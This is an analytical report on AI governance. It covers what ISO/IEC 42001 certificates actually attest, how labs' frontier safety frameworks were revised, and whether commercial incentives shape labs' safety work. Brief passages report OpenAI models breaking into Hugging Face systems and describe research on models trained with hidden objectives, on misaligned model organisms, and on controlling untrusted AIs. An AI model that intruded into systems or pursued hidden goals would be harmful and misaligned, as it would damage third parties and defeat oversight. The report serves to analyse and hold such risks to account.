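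Certifiers and customers' advisers agree on the limits of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Manimbo (2026) concedes in *Understanding ISO 42001* that the standard "does not regulate AI outputs". Manimbo leads AI and ISO services at Schellman, which sells the certification and certified both Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Anthropic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a certificate does not attest that any particular system is lawful or fair. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) proposes a way to audit AI that controls physical machines, such as robotaxis. It adds a separate diagnosis of the machine's security to each line of the audit because the standard has no security levels for a system's components.

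### Inside and outside the scope

In November 2024, AWS announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services. Amazon Bedrock gives customers access to AI models, Amazon Q Business is an assistant for office workers, Textract extracts text from documents, and Transcribe turns speech into text. The auditors certified how AWS manages AI across those services.

That scope excludes other AWS AI services, such as Amazon Augmented AI, which was not one of the four but appears in the much longer list of services that AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* gives for other ISO standards. AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* says that customers who build on a covered service do not become certified "by association". Bedrock also offers models that other companies trained, and a certificate for AWS's management of Bedrock is not evidence of how well those companies trained and tested them.

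A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) covers Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work. The scope includes all the AI-based products the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents, when they run in cloud environments the company manages. It also includes models that Automation Anywhere built itself and language models it gets through Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The certificate names the departments involved and one location, the headquarters in San Jose. It lists the company's roles as provider and user, but not producer, so a buyer interested in the models the company built might ask why producer is missing.

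The certificate gives the version and date of the statement of applicability but doesn't reproduce it, so a reader can't tell which controls the company excluded. The small print says the certificate "shall in no way imply" that the company's products or services are certified, even those within the scope.

Two companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have had quite different things audited. Auditdata's *Certificate* covers the Danish company's use of AI to help develop, run and improve its products, to provide consulting and to support its own office work. A customer who saw only "ISO 42001 certified" might assume the auditors had looked at AI inside the products.

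Companies have less freedom to choose the scope of their certification than Manimbo suggests in saying that they can set it "as they see fit". The rules for certifiers come from ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard published in 2025, and NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces many of them. The certifier must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. This should stop a company from certifying an AI product while leaving out the team that handles its failures, but it doesn't oblige the company to certify its other products. When the management system covers only part of a company, "top management" means the people who run that part, so the chief executive may have little to do with it.

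### Five companies and their certificates

All but one of the dates below come from the companies' own announcements (AWS; Manfra, 2024, *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*; Anthropic, 2025; Microsoft, 2025). The earlier Microsoft date comes from Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test*.

| Company | Date | Scope as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
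| Amazon | November 2024 | Four AWS services |
| Google | December 2024 | Google Cloud's AI management system; Google now lists Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app |
| Anthropic | January 2025 | "Our AI management system" |
| Microsoft | March 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat |
| Microsoft | July 2025 | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | No date given | Consumer and business AI products and models |

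OpenAI describes the broadest scope. According to its *Security & privacy* page, its AI management system covers the company as both producer and provider. The page also carries a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table of which products fall under which audits, has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, and its *Trust Portal* lists its other ISO certificates but not this one. A customer who cares about the certification should ask to see the certificate.

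Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify which products or activities the certificate covers, though it directs readers to the company's Trust Center for a copy. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work. Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) doesn't give a scope. The scope matters a great deal for safety, because it could include the training and testing of new models or begin only when the company offers a finished model to businesses.

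The companies also make different claims about their certificates. AWS says the auditors confirmed that it is "taking proactive steps to manage risks", which is roughly accurate. Anthropic hopes the certificate offers assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety", but an audit of processes can support a claim about a company's intentions only indirectly. Google made the strongest claim in its announcement, where Manfra told customers that the certificate gives assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". The standard sets requirements for how a company manages those services, and certifiers must not let clients use a certificate to imply that a service itself is certified.

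### What the auditors see

The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 address some of the weaknesses that Iatridis and Kesidou found in older certification. An auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year with AI systems, which may be part of those four. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning. Certifiers may not outsource the audit or advise their clients on managing AI. But for up to two years after the standard's publication, someone can qualify to lead an AI audit by taking part in three information security audits instead of three AI audits. AWS and Google got their certificates in 2024, before these AI-specific rules existed.

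Clients can also withhold evidence. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether any records, source code or raw data are too sensitive to show. It must then judge whether it can do an adequate audit without them. If it can't, the audit must wait until the client grants access. This is a reasonable compromise for a lab with valuable secrets, but it means a commercial certifier must decide whether to turn away a client for withholding the evidence that would reveal most about a model.

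Both AWS and Microsoft have advertised later audits that found nothing wrong. AWS had "no findings" in November 2025, and Help Net Security reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot had no non-conformities or suggested improvements for the second audit in a row. These results could come from excellent management or from undemanding audits. The announcements don't show which, or how often the products gave harmful answers. Microsoft deserves some credit because, according to its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, its audit report is available through an online portal.

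### How certifiers sell the standard

Certifiers' business case for the standard closely resembles the one Tonello described for good corporate behaviour. According to BSI's *AI management system certification* (2024), an AI management system "enhances operational efficiency". Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* offers "competitive market differentiation", and IEC (2023), which sells copies of the standard, lists "cost savings and efficiency gains" among its benefits. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* comes closer to a moral appeal, but it still presents certification as a way to demonstrate a commitment to safe and ethical AI. E Com Security Solutions, a consultancy that prepares companies for the audit, advertises that all its clients pass on the first attempt.

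These pages are good evidence of which arguments sellers expect to work, but they aren't evidence that the benefits are real. They also don't show whether a company got certified because of these arguments or because its customers demanded it.

Regulation is also part of the pitch. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a company that follows the standard will have done much of the work that the EU's AI Act requires. But it doesn't get the legal presumption of compliance, which will come with separate European standards that were still being drafted in October 2026.

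### No studies of safety

There seem to be no independent studies of whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 cause less harm than others, or of how thoroughly they follow the standard. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on scoring AI risks, cites two empirical studies of the standard, one in logistics and one in clinical settings, which report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust. A company could gain reputation and customer trust from the certificate alone, regardless of what its staff did.

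Companies' own accounts give some idea of the work involved. *TVS Sidekick* (2025), a paper about an AI assistant at the British arm of a supply chain company, reports that staff began by mapping the new requirements onto the firm's existing management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, and the environment. They also chose metrics for monitoring the assistant. Reusing existing systems can put AI risks in front of people who already know how to deal with problems, but it could equally mean adding "AI" to documents that nobody reads.

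In a case study, Schellman recounts that its client StackAware, an AI consultancy, stressed the importance of writing its documents "with the view for external review". Auditors need documents to read, but the Greek firms that updated their records just before each audit were also writing for the auditor.

### Reports without checks

The most serious recent allegations of hollow compliance in the technology industry concern security, not AI management. In March 2026 an anonymous critic accused Delve, a startup that used AI to help companies pass security audits, of producing false evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions for them and using firms that approved reports without real checks (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). The allegations covered ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside accountant assesses how a supplier protects its customers' data.

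Delve denied this. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), it said that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that what critics called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. Templates could explain some repeated wording, but they are a less convincing explanation if 493 of 494 leaked reports were almost identical, down to the same typo, as WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports. Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, cut ties with it, and a class action followed.

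If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies may have been relying on poorly supported assurances. Delve's clients wanted a report because their own customers demanded one, and Delve promised it in days, although the usual process takes six to twelve months. When buyers accept any report, the supplier that gets one fastest has an advantage. Companies seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification have the same incentive, although no comparable case involving that standard has become public. The ban on certifiers advising their clients should help, but a similar ban already applied to accredited certifiers of ISO 27001.

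### Is the certificate worth asking for?

Manimbo argues that many AI failures come from organisational weaknesses, such as unclear accountability and poor monitoring, more than from algorithms alone. If so, a standard that requires a company to name who is responsible for a model and record their decisions addresses a real cause of harm. The American research on workplace injuries suggests that a process standard can improve results when the harm is frequent and costs the firm money. A hospital with no AI specialists can also ask a supplier for a certificate more easily than it can test a model.

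However, the company chooses the certificate's scope, how much risk it will accept and, within limits, which controls it uses. A lab could meet the standard with weak protection for its model weights if its managers had considered the risk and accepted it. Preparing for the audit also takes time from staff who might otherwise be testing models. The certificate is most harmful when a buyer relies on it and asks no further questions.

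The certificate is more useful as a guide to what a buyer can request. A buyer can ask for the statement of applicability, the reasons for each exclusion, the impact assessment for the product it wants and the latest audit report. The people outside the company whom the impact assessment is meant to protect can find out less. A certifier must confirm a certificate's validity and scope to anyone who asks, but it has to keep almost everything else it learned confidential unless the company agrees to release it.

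## What do AI labs' safety frameworks promise, and how are they presented?

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 decides for itself how much risk to accept. The leading labs have published their own rules for the most severe risks, such as a model helping somebody build a biological weapon, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would each write one. At least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025).

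### From a test result to a decision

Most frameworks consist of if-then rules. A lab names a dangerous capability and tests its models for it. The tests have to draw out the most a model can do, because attackers may try harder than the testers did. If a model has the capability, or the lab can't rule it out, the model needs stronger safeguards, and someone decides whether those safeguards are good enough for development or release to continue.

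OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. Staff report their test results and planned safeguards to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. A safety committee of the board can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

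OpenAI had to apply these rules in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. OpenAI tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, and set up automatic monitoring of the model's reasoning for risky behaviour. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing. Four weeks after the announcement, OpenAI released Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was Critical. OpenAI had said it would at first limit the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

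The threshold seems to have prompted expensive work that few customers would notice, although OpenAI also had another reason to improve security. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites an incident in which other OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had likewise added safeguards in 2025 when their tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons.

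It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues interpret version 2 of its framework as a commitment to "halt further development" at the Critical level. OpenAI kept developing Astra under stricter controls, which may be consistent with the commitment if the controls were strong enough. However, the researchers, who work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, gave OpenAI only 10% for defining how well it must protect a model's weights, so outsiders had little to check the decision against.

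### Firm promises and conditional ones

The table compares what five labs promise about stopping. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, it uses the framework versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which the labs may have since replaced.

| Framework | Promise to stop or delay | Role of competitors | Left to the lab's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Will delay its most capable models in two situations | Both situations depend on what competitors are doing | Whether the evidence about competitors is clear enough |
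| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Will halt development at the Critical level | OpenAI may take competitors' safeguards into account | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | No clear commitment | A small added risk compared with competitors can justify release | Which safeguards to use |
| Meta (February 2025) | Will stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" an attack | What counts as a "moderate" level of risk |
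| xAI (August 2025) | "May" temporarily shut a system down | None that SaferAI reports | Whether a risk is "material and unjustifiable" |

The firmest promises are mostly about procedure. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, protecting staff from retaliation if they report violations, and commissioning an outside review about once a year. Like ISO/IEC 42001 auditors, the reviewers check whether Anthropic followed its procedures and do not assess the outcomes. But Anthropic also promises some actual protection by committing to keep its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, regardless of what its competitors do.

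Four of the five labs allow themselves to take competitors into account. The argument is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already get a similar one elsewhere. Suppose a group of attackers has a 5% chance of success with one lab's unprotected model, and a 5.5% chance with two labs' models. Each lab can truthfully say that it adds only half a percentage point to the risk the other already creates. If both had protected their models, there might be almost no risk. Stelling and colleagues add that when labs measure themselves against each other, one lab that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. But they also cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, which points out that fixed thresholds could put a careful lab at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

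Labs can also rewrite their promises. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a "living document", and Anthropic describes its policy the same way. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised it four more times in less than five months.

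### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause if its safeguards fell behind. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in 2023, says the first goal of such policies is to create "forcing functions", since a lab that cannot train its next model without better safeguards has an urgent reason to build them.

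A rule that blocks a model's release until safety testing is done gives the company a financial reason to do testing that would otherwise lose money. In the invented budget of five controls, dangerous-capability testing cost 50 and brought the company only 10. If the company's policy blocks a model worth 200 until the testing is done, the testing brings in 210. But the company wrote the rule and can change it, so the strength of the incentive depends on how much embarrassment, staff anger or legal trouble a change would cause.

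Anthropic loosened several details before it changed the main commitment. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to as much as six, saying the old schedule had forced teams to test often at the expense of testing well. It also replaced lists of specific safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It considered misuse of the public product more likely to lead to catastrophe than theft by an employee. These reasons are plausible, but each change also made the policy easier to satisfy.

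*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) completely rewrote Anthropic's earlier policy. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer promises to meet the industry-wide recommendations alone. It attributes this change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one lab paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful labs would set the pace, and the paused lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Askell and colleagues described the same problem in 2019.

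Under the new policy, Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is about to, can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither commitment applies if a single careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic doesn't know how careful its competitors are. "Highly capable" means past the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met this threshold. In April 2026 it added that it may pause in other situations too, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

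The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and admit when the absolute risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If Anthropic relies heavily in a report on the argument that other labs' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the trust must both approve that report. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on safeguards.

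Version 3.4 makes smaller changes, some of which strengthen Anthropic's commitments and some of which weaken them. Anthropic must now disclose when it removes material from the public version of a risk report. But it now promises to show the complete report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It also clarified that even a large speedup from AI would not meet the threshold for automated AI research if other factors caused overall progress to hold steady or slow.

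GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its limits than keep a commitment on paper that it won't follow, but it fears that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. We can accept the point about honesty and still think the new promise gives Anthropic less commercial reason to finish its safeguards than the old one did. It provides that reason only when competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful, which is also when Anthropic would lose least by pausing.

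### Revisions at other labs

Google DeepMind announced its September 2025 revision under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The revised framework was the only one of the 12 to cover all four of SaferAI's suggested risk areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. But Stelling and colleagues found that other parts had become vaguer. The previous version gave a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the new one gives no number. Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and added the provision on competitors.

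xAI's draft of February 2025 included specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Where the draft had promised to notify law enforcement immediately of some threats, the final version said xAI "may" do so. xAI had promised to share its test results, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually publish them.

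In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". It narrowed its focus partly by no longer tracking persuasion, a change that Fortune put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi was unconvinced, noting in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's earlier Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. Another critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was better structured and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

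OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026. That month the Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A lab can weaken the wording of its safety framework without weakening its practices. It may simplify the public document while improving its internal processes, and vague promises carry less legal risk now that California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But outsiders can't tell whether the lab is doing less safety work, especially when it gives no clear reason for the change, as with xAI and Google DeepMind.

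### Telling customers about it

Anthropic's 2023 announcement came closest to a business case. In it, Anthropic assured businesses that the policy would not disrupt the products they were using, and hoped for a "race to the top" in which competition would push labs to solve safety problems. The assurance addressed a natural worry for a company deciding whether to build on Claude, Anthropic's model, which was that it might lose access to the model because of a safety policy. But the assurance fit poorly with a promise to stop training if necessary.

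Anthropic has since been more open about the conflict. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, it explains that it sets public safety goals partly because the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is almost the opposite of a business case, since a company wouldn't need public goals to make it do work that was already profitable. Anthropic doesn't treat these goals as binding, but it promises to report whether it meets them.

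Other companies describe the benefits of AI more than the benefits of safety. On its website, Anthropic (2026) also introduces its policy with advances in science, healthcare and education before turning to risks. OpenAI starts its framework with its mission to benefit humanity. Google DeepMind writes of balancing "safety with innovation", and Meta of advancing the state of the art and releasing models responsibly. xAI says it "seriously considers safety and security" and warns that AI could help bad actors make weapons. The certifiers' advertisements, by contrast, promise efficiency and competitive advantage. OpenAI (2026) does stress, in a separate document on legal compliance published in May 2026, that its main framework includes practices beyond what the law requires, which might reassure a cautious customer.

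A warning can also be good publicity. In its safety overview, OpenAI introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. The first safety point was that the model was "a significant step up in cyber capabilities", which a bank's security team might want. Announcing that a model has crossed a danger threshold may therefore hurt a lab less than it seems, provided the lab can still sell the model.

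Like the certifiers' advertisements, these announcements don't show which arguments persuaded managers to pay for the safeguards, or whether managers needed persuading.

### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (absent) to 100% (exemplary) and weighted the criteria by importance. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

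| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

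Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score was 6% for measures to keep control of a model that acts against its developers' wishes.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet, which would explain why even the best scores for risk analysis are low. That explanation doesn't apply to governance, where banks and nuclear plants have decades of experience and a company that copied its peers' best practices would score 75%. Most of the frameworks explain how the company decides whether to release a model, but they rarely provide for anyone independent to challenge the decision. Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a senior risk officer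 in any detail. In the interviews at other technology companies, staff also had trouble winning support for anything that could block a release.

The scores measure what companies wrote down. Google DeepMind lost points for removing the names of its safety councils, though the councils may still be meeting. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good, so a company can score well on a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write the framework that came third, with 24%. Anthropic's score is for the version of its framework that still contained the promise to pause.

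### Do companies do more of what customers can see?

A company that followed the business case would favour safety work its customers notice, as the manager in the invented budget did. Testing this requires comparing different kinds of safety work at the same companies, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison. It covers 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% before the group discussed the rest. On average, companies met 53% of the indicators, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

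| Commitment | Average score | Would customers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images (content provenance) | 92% | Yes |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | Yes |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Partly |
| Sharing information on risks with companies and governments | 53% | Rarely |
| Red-teaming (having people attack a model to find weaknesses) | 35% | Only in reports |
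| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% | Yes |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Partly |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | No |

The two figures for weight security differ because the paper gives the software company Palantir 0% in the text and 100% in the table. Weight security ranks last with either figure. The 92% for provenance is too high because companies with no audio or image models met that commitment automatically. The eight companies that had such models averaged 84%, still the highest of any commitment.

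The highest and lowest scores in the table fit the business case well, since customers can see a label on an image but not who has access to a model's weights. The scores in the middle fit less well. Using AI to fight disease or climate change is excellent publicity, yet companies scored no better on it than on red-teaming. None of the 16 companies earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies scored higher on information sharing than its low visibility would suggest, but every company got a point there just for belonging to a government consortium.

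The researchers scored public evidence, so visible work would have scored higher even if companies had done every kind equally well. This bias is worse for security, because labs have reason to keep their defences secret when describing them in detail may help a thief. But secrecy can't fully explain the low score for security. Each security indicator was met by at least one company, and in SaferAI's later assessment Amazon scored 74% for its security measures after filling nearly three pages with details such as its encryption standards. No company scored above 40% for its safeguards against misuse. Amazon also sells cloud computing to customers who have reason to care about security, which gives it a reason to describe its measures. Secrecy explains the low score on rewards for reporting flaws even less well, because those rewards work only if people know about them.

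Differences in cost and difficulty probably matter too. Companies that wanted to label images could use a shared industry standard, and six of the eight with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of the group behind it. Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service is much harder. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises "moonshot" research on security against the best-resourced attackers, which suggests it doesn't yet know how to stop them. The security commitment also made little sense for some companies, such as those that mostly used other developers' models. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect.

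Comparing two kinds of public reporting avoids some of these problems, because neither would usually require a company to reveal how it guards its weights. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang, Huang and colleagues call "clearly incentivized by market forces", but only five reported the results of safety evaluations. We would expect this difference if companies publish what helps to sell a model. Commercial appeal isn't the only explanation, though. Some companies may not have run safety tests, or may have withheld results that could embarrass them or show attackers what to try.

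Public documents are not enough to determine how much safety work companies do out of public view. An auditor with access to a lab's budgets and security records could compare its spending on visible and hidden controls, adjusting for how much each control costs to do properly. Anthropic's annual review of its procedures does not include this comparison.

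## Does commercial benefit predict which safety research labs do?

Labs publish much of their safety research, so outsiders can sort the papers by topic. If commercial benefit decides what labs study, most of the papers should address problems whose solutions also improve the product. A count of papers is evidence about the incentive to do profitable research, but it can't show whether staff told their managers that the research would be good for business.

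Training from human feedback is the clearest example of research that has both safety and commercial benefits. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Researchers developed the technique for safety, but it also made models far better at following instructions. Reducing false statements also has both benefits, because a bank or a hospital can't rely on a model that makes things up. Making a model harder to misuse protects possible victims and helps the company avoid scandals.

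Other safety research has much less commercial benefit for a company. If two firms' pricing systems learn to collude, the firms' customers pay the higher prices, not the lab that built the systems. Customers aren't asking for research on whether future models might seek power, and the harm it addresses may be years away.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers call what developers give up to make a model safe the "alignment tax". According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, this includes money, developers' time, computing power and performance. Nobody has a reason to release an unsafe model if the tax is zero, but almost nobody will make a model safe if that ruins its performance. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting companies to accept the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and doing research to reduce it.

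AE Studio, a software consultancy that also does alignment research, argues in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that making a model safer can also make it more capable. Its main example is training on human feedback, which made GPT-4 both safer and more useful than the version that had only learned to predict text. Even labs that seem to care little about safety use the technique. AE Studio also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved large models but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable. AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* makes the business case that alignment research is "likely actually key to maintaining a competitive edge".

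Readers of the original post raised several objections. One pointed out that human feedback training teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. Training it only to be helpful would probably make it more useful to many customers, so teaching refusals may still make the model less useful to them, even if the training as a whole doesn't. Another reader argued that human feedback training hides problems, because it teaches models to avoid whatever people can recognise as bad.

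The most important objection for a company's budget is that a profitable safety technique may still earn less than another use of the same money. Suppose a lab spends 10 on a safety technique and earns 15 from the improved model. If spending the same 10 on coding skills would have earned 25, the lab gives up 10 by choosing safety. AE Studio replied that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way to improve certain abilities. That could be true of human feedback, but it is a much stronger claim than that a technique is profitable.

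### Eighty papers from three labs

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI on developing AI that is unlikely to lead to large-scale accidents or misuse. They searched the labs' websites and a preprint server for papers from January 2022 to July 2024, found 80, and assigned each to a single approach. Nine of the eleven approaches had at least one paper. They also described, without giving scores, how each approach might help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its models. The last column of the table summarizes these descriptions.

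| Approach | Papers | Benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Much more helpful models, fewer offensive answers |
| Mechanistic interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) | 19 | Attracts staff, may help with future rules, indirectly helps design better models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Fewer embarrassing failures, use in riskier settings |
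| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence for regulators and the public |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Little for now, and may make models less useful |
| Honest AI | 3 | More reliable answers, new markets |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's methods that are safer from the start) | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law, prevents damaging leaks |
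| Model organisms of misalignment (models deliberately built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little, and may invite regulation or lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Useful as agents spread, but nobody knows whom to blame for failures |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | Little, except that it could let a lab release a model it doesn't fully trust |

The top four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%, and companies have some commercial reason to pursue all four. The approaches that offer a company least have few papers or none. This roughly fits the commercial explanation, but two approaches fit it badly. Honest AI would make products more valuable, yet it has only 3 papers. Interpretability has 19, although its benefits are indirect and customers rarely notice it. Anthropic wrote most of those 19, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the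 company's history and values may explain them better than general corporate incentives do.

The same researchers counted the papers and described the incentives, and it is easier to think of a benefit for an approach that companies are already pursuing. The count is also disputed. In the comments on Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the dataset missed about half of his lab's interpretability work. He also thought the human feedback category was too broad because it covered almost any paper on post-training that mentioned aligning a model. Delaney replied that neither search method had found the missing papers and that adding them by hand would be unfair to the other labs. If Conmy is right on both points, the labs did more research with indirect commercial benefits and less with obvious ones than the table shows,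 so the commercial pattern is weaker.

### Three predictions

Delaney and colleagues predicted that labs would continue to neglect model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. A proper test would repeat the count with the same categories, but individual papers and counts of related topics allow a rougher test.

The prediction about model organisms looks wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic described training a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asking four teams to discover it. Delaney and colleagues had allowed for this, since Anthropic pioneered the approach and might continue it against its commercial interests. But OpenAI also published a study in June 2025 of models that began to misbehave in many ways after training on wrong answers in a narrow subject. Perhaps the commercial incentives against this work were weaker than they seemed. One of Stein-Perlman's readers noted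 that if researchers struggle to produce a misaligned model, that is evidence that alignment is easier than feared, and a company worried about regulation would be glad to publish it.

Multi-agent safety is harder to judge. A later count found that research on the safety of AI agents, including how they interact, was "notably absent" from company papers up to March 2025. In December 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a paper on the dangers that large groups of cooperating agents could pose. Labs now sell agents that work in teams, so a failure between two agents is more likely to be a product fault than it was in 2024. If this research grows, it will be because the incentive changed, which would support the commercial explanation even though the prediction failed.

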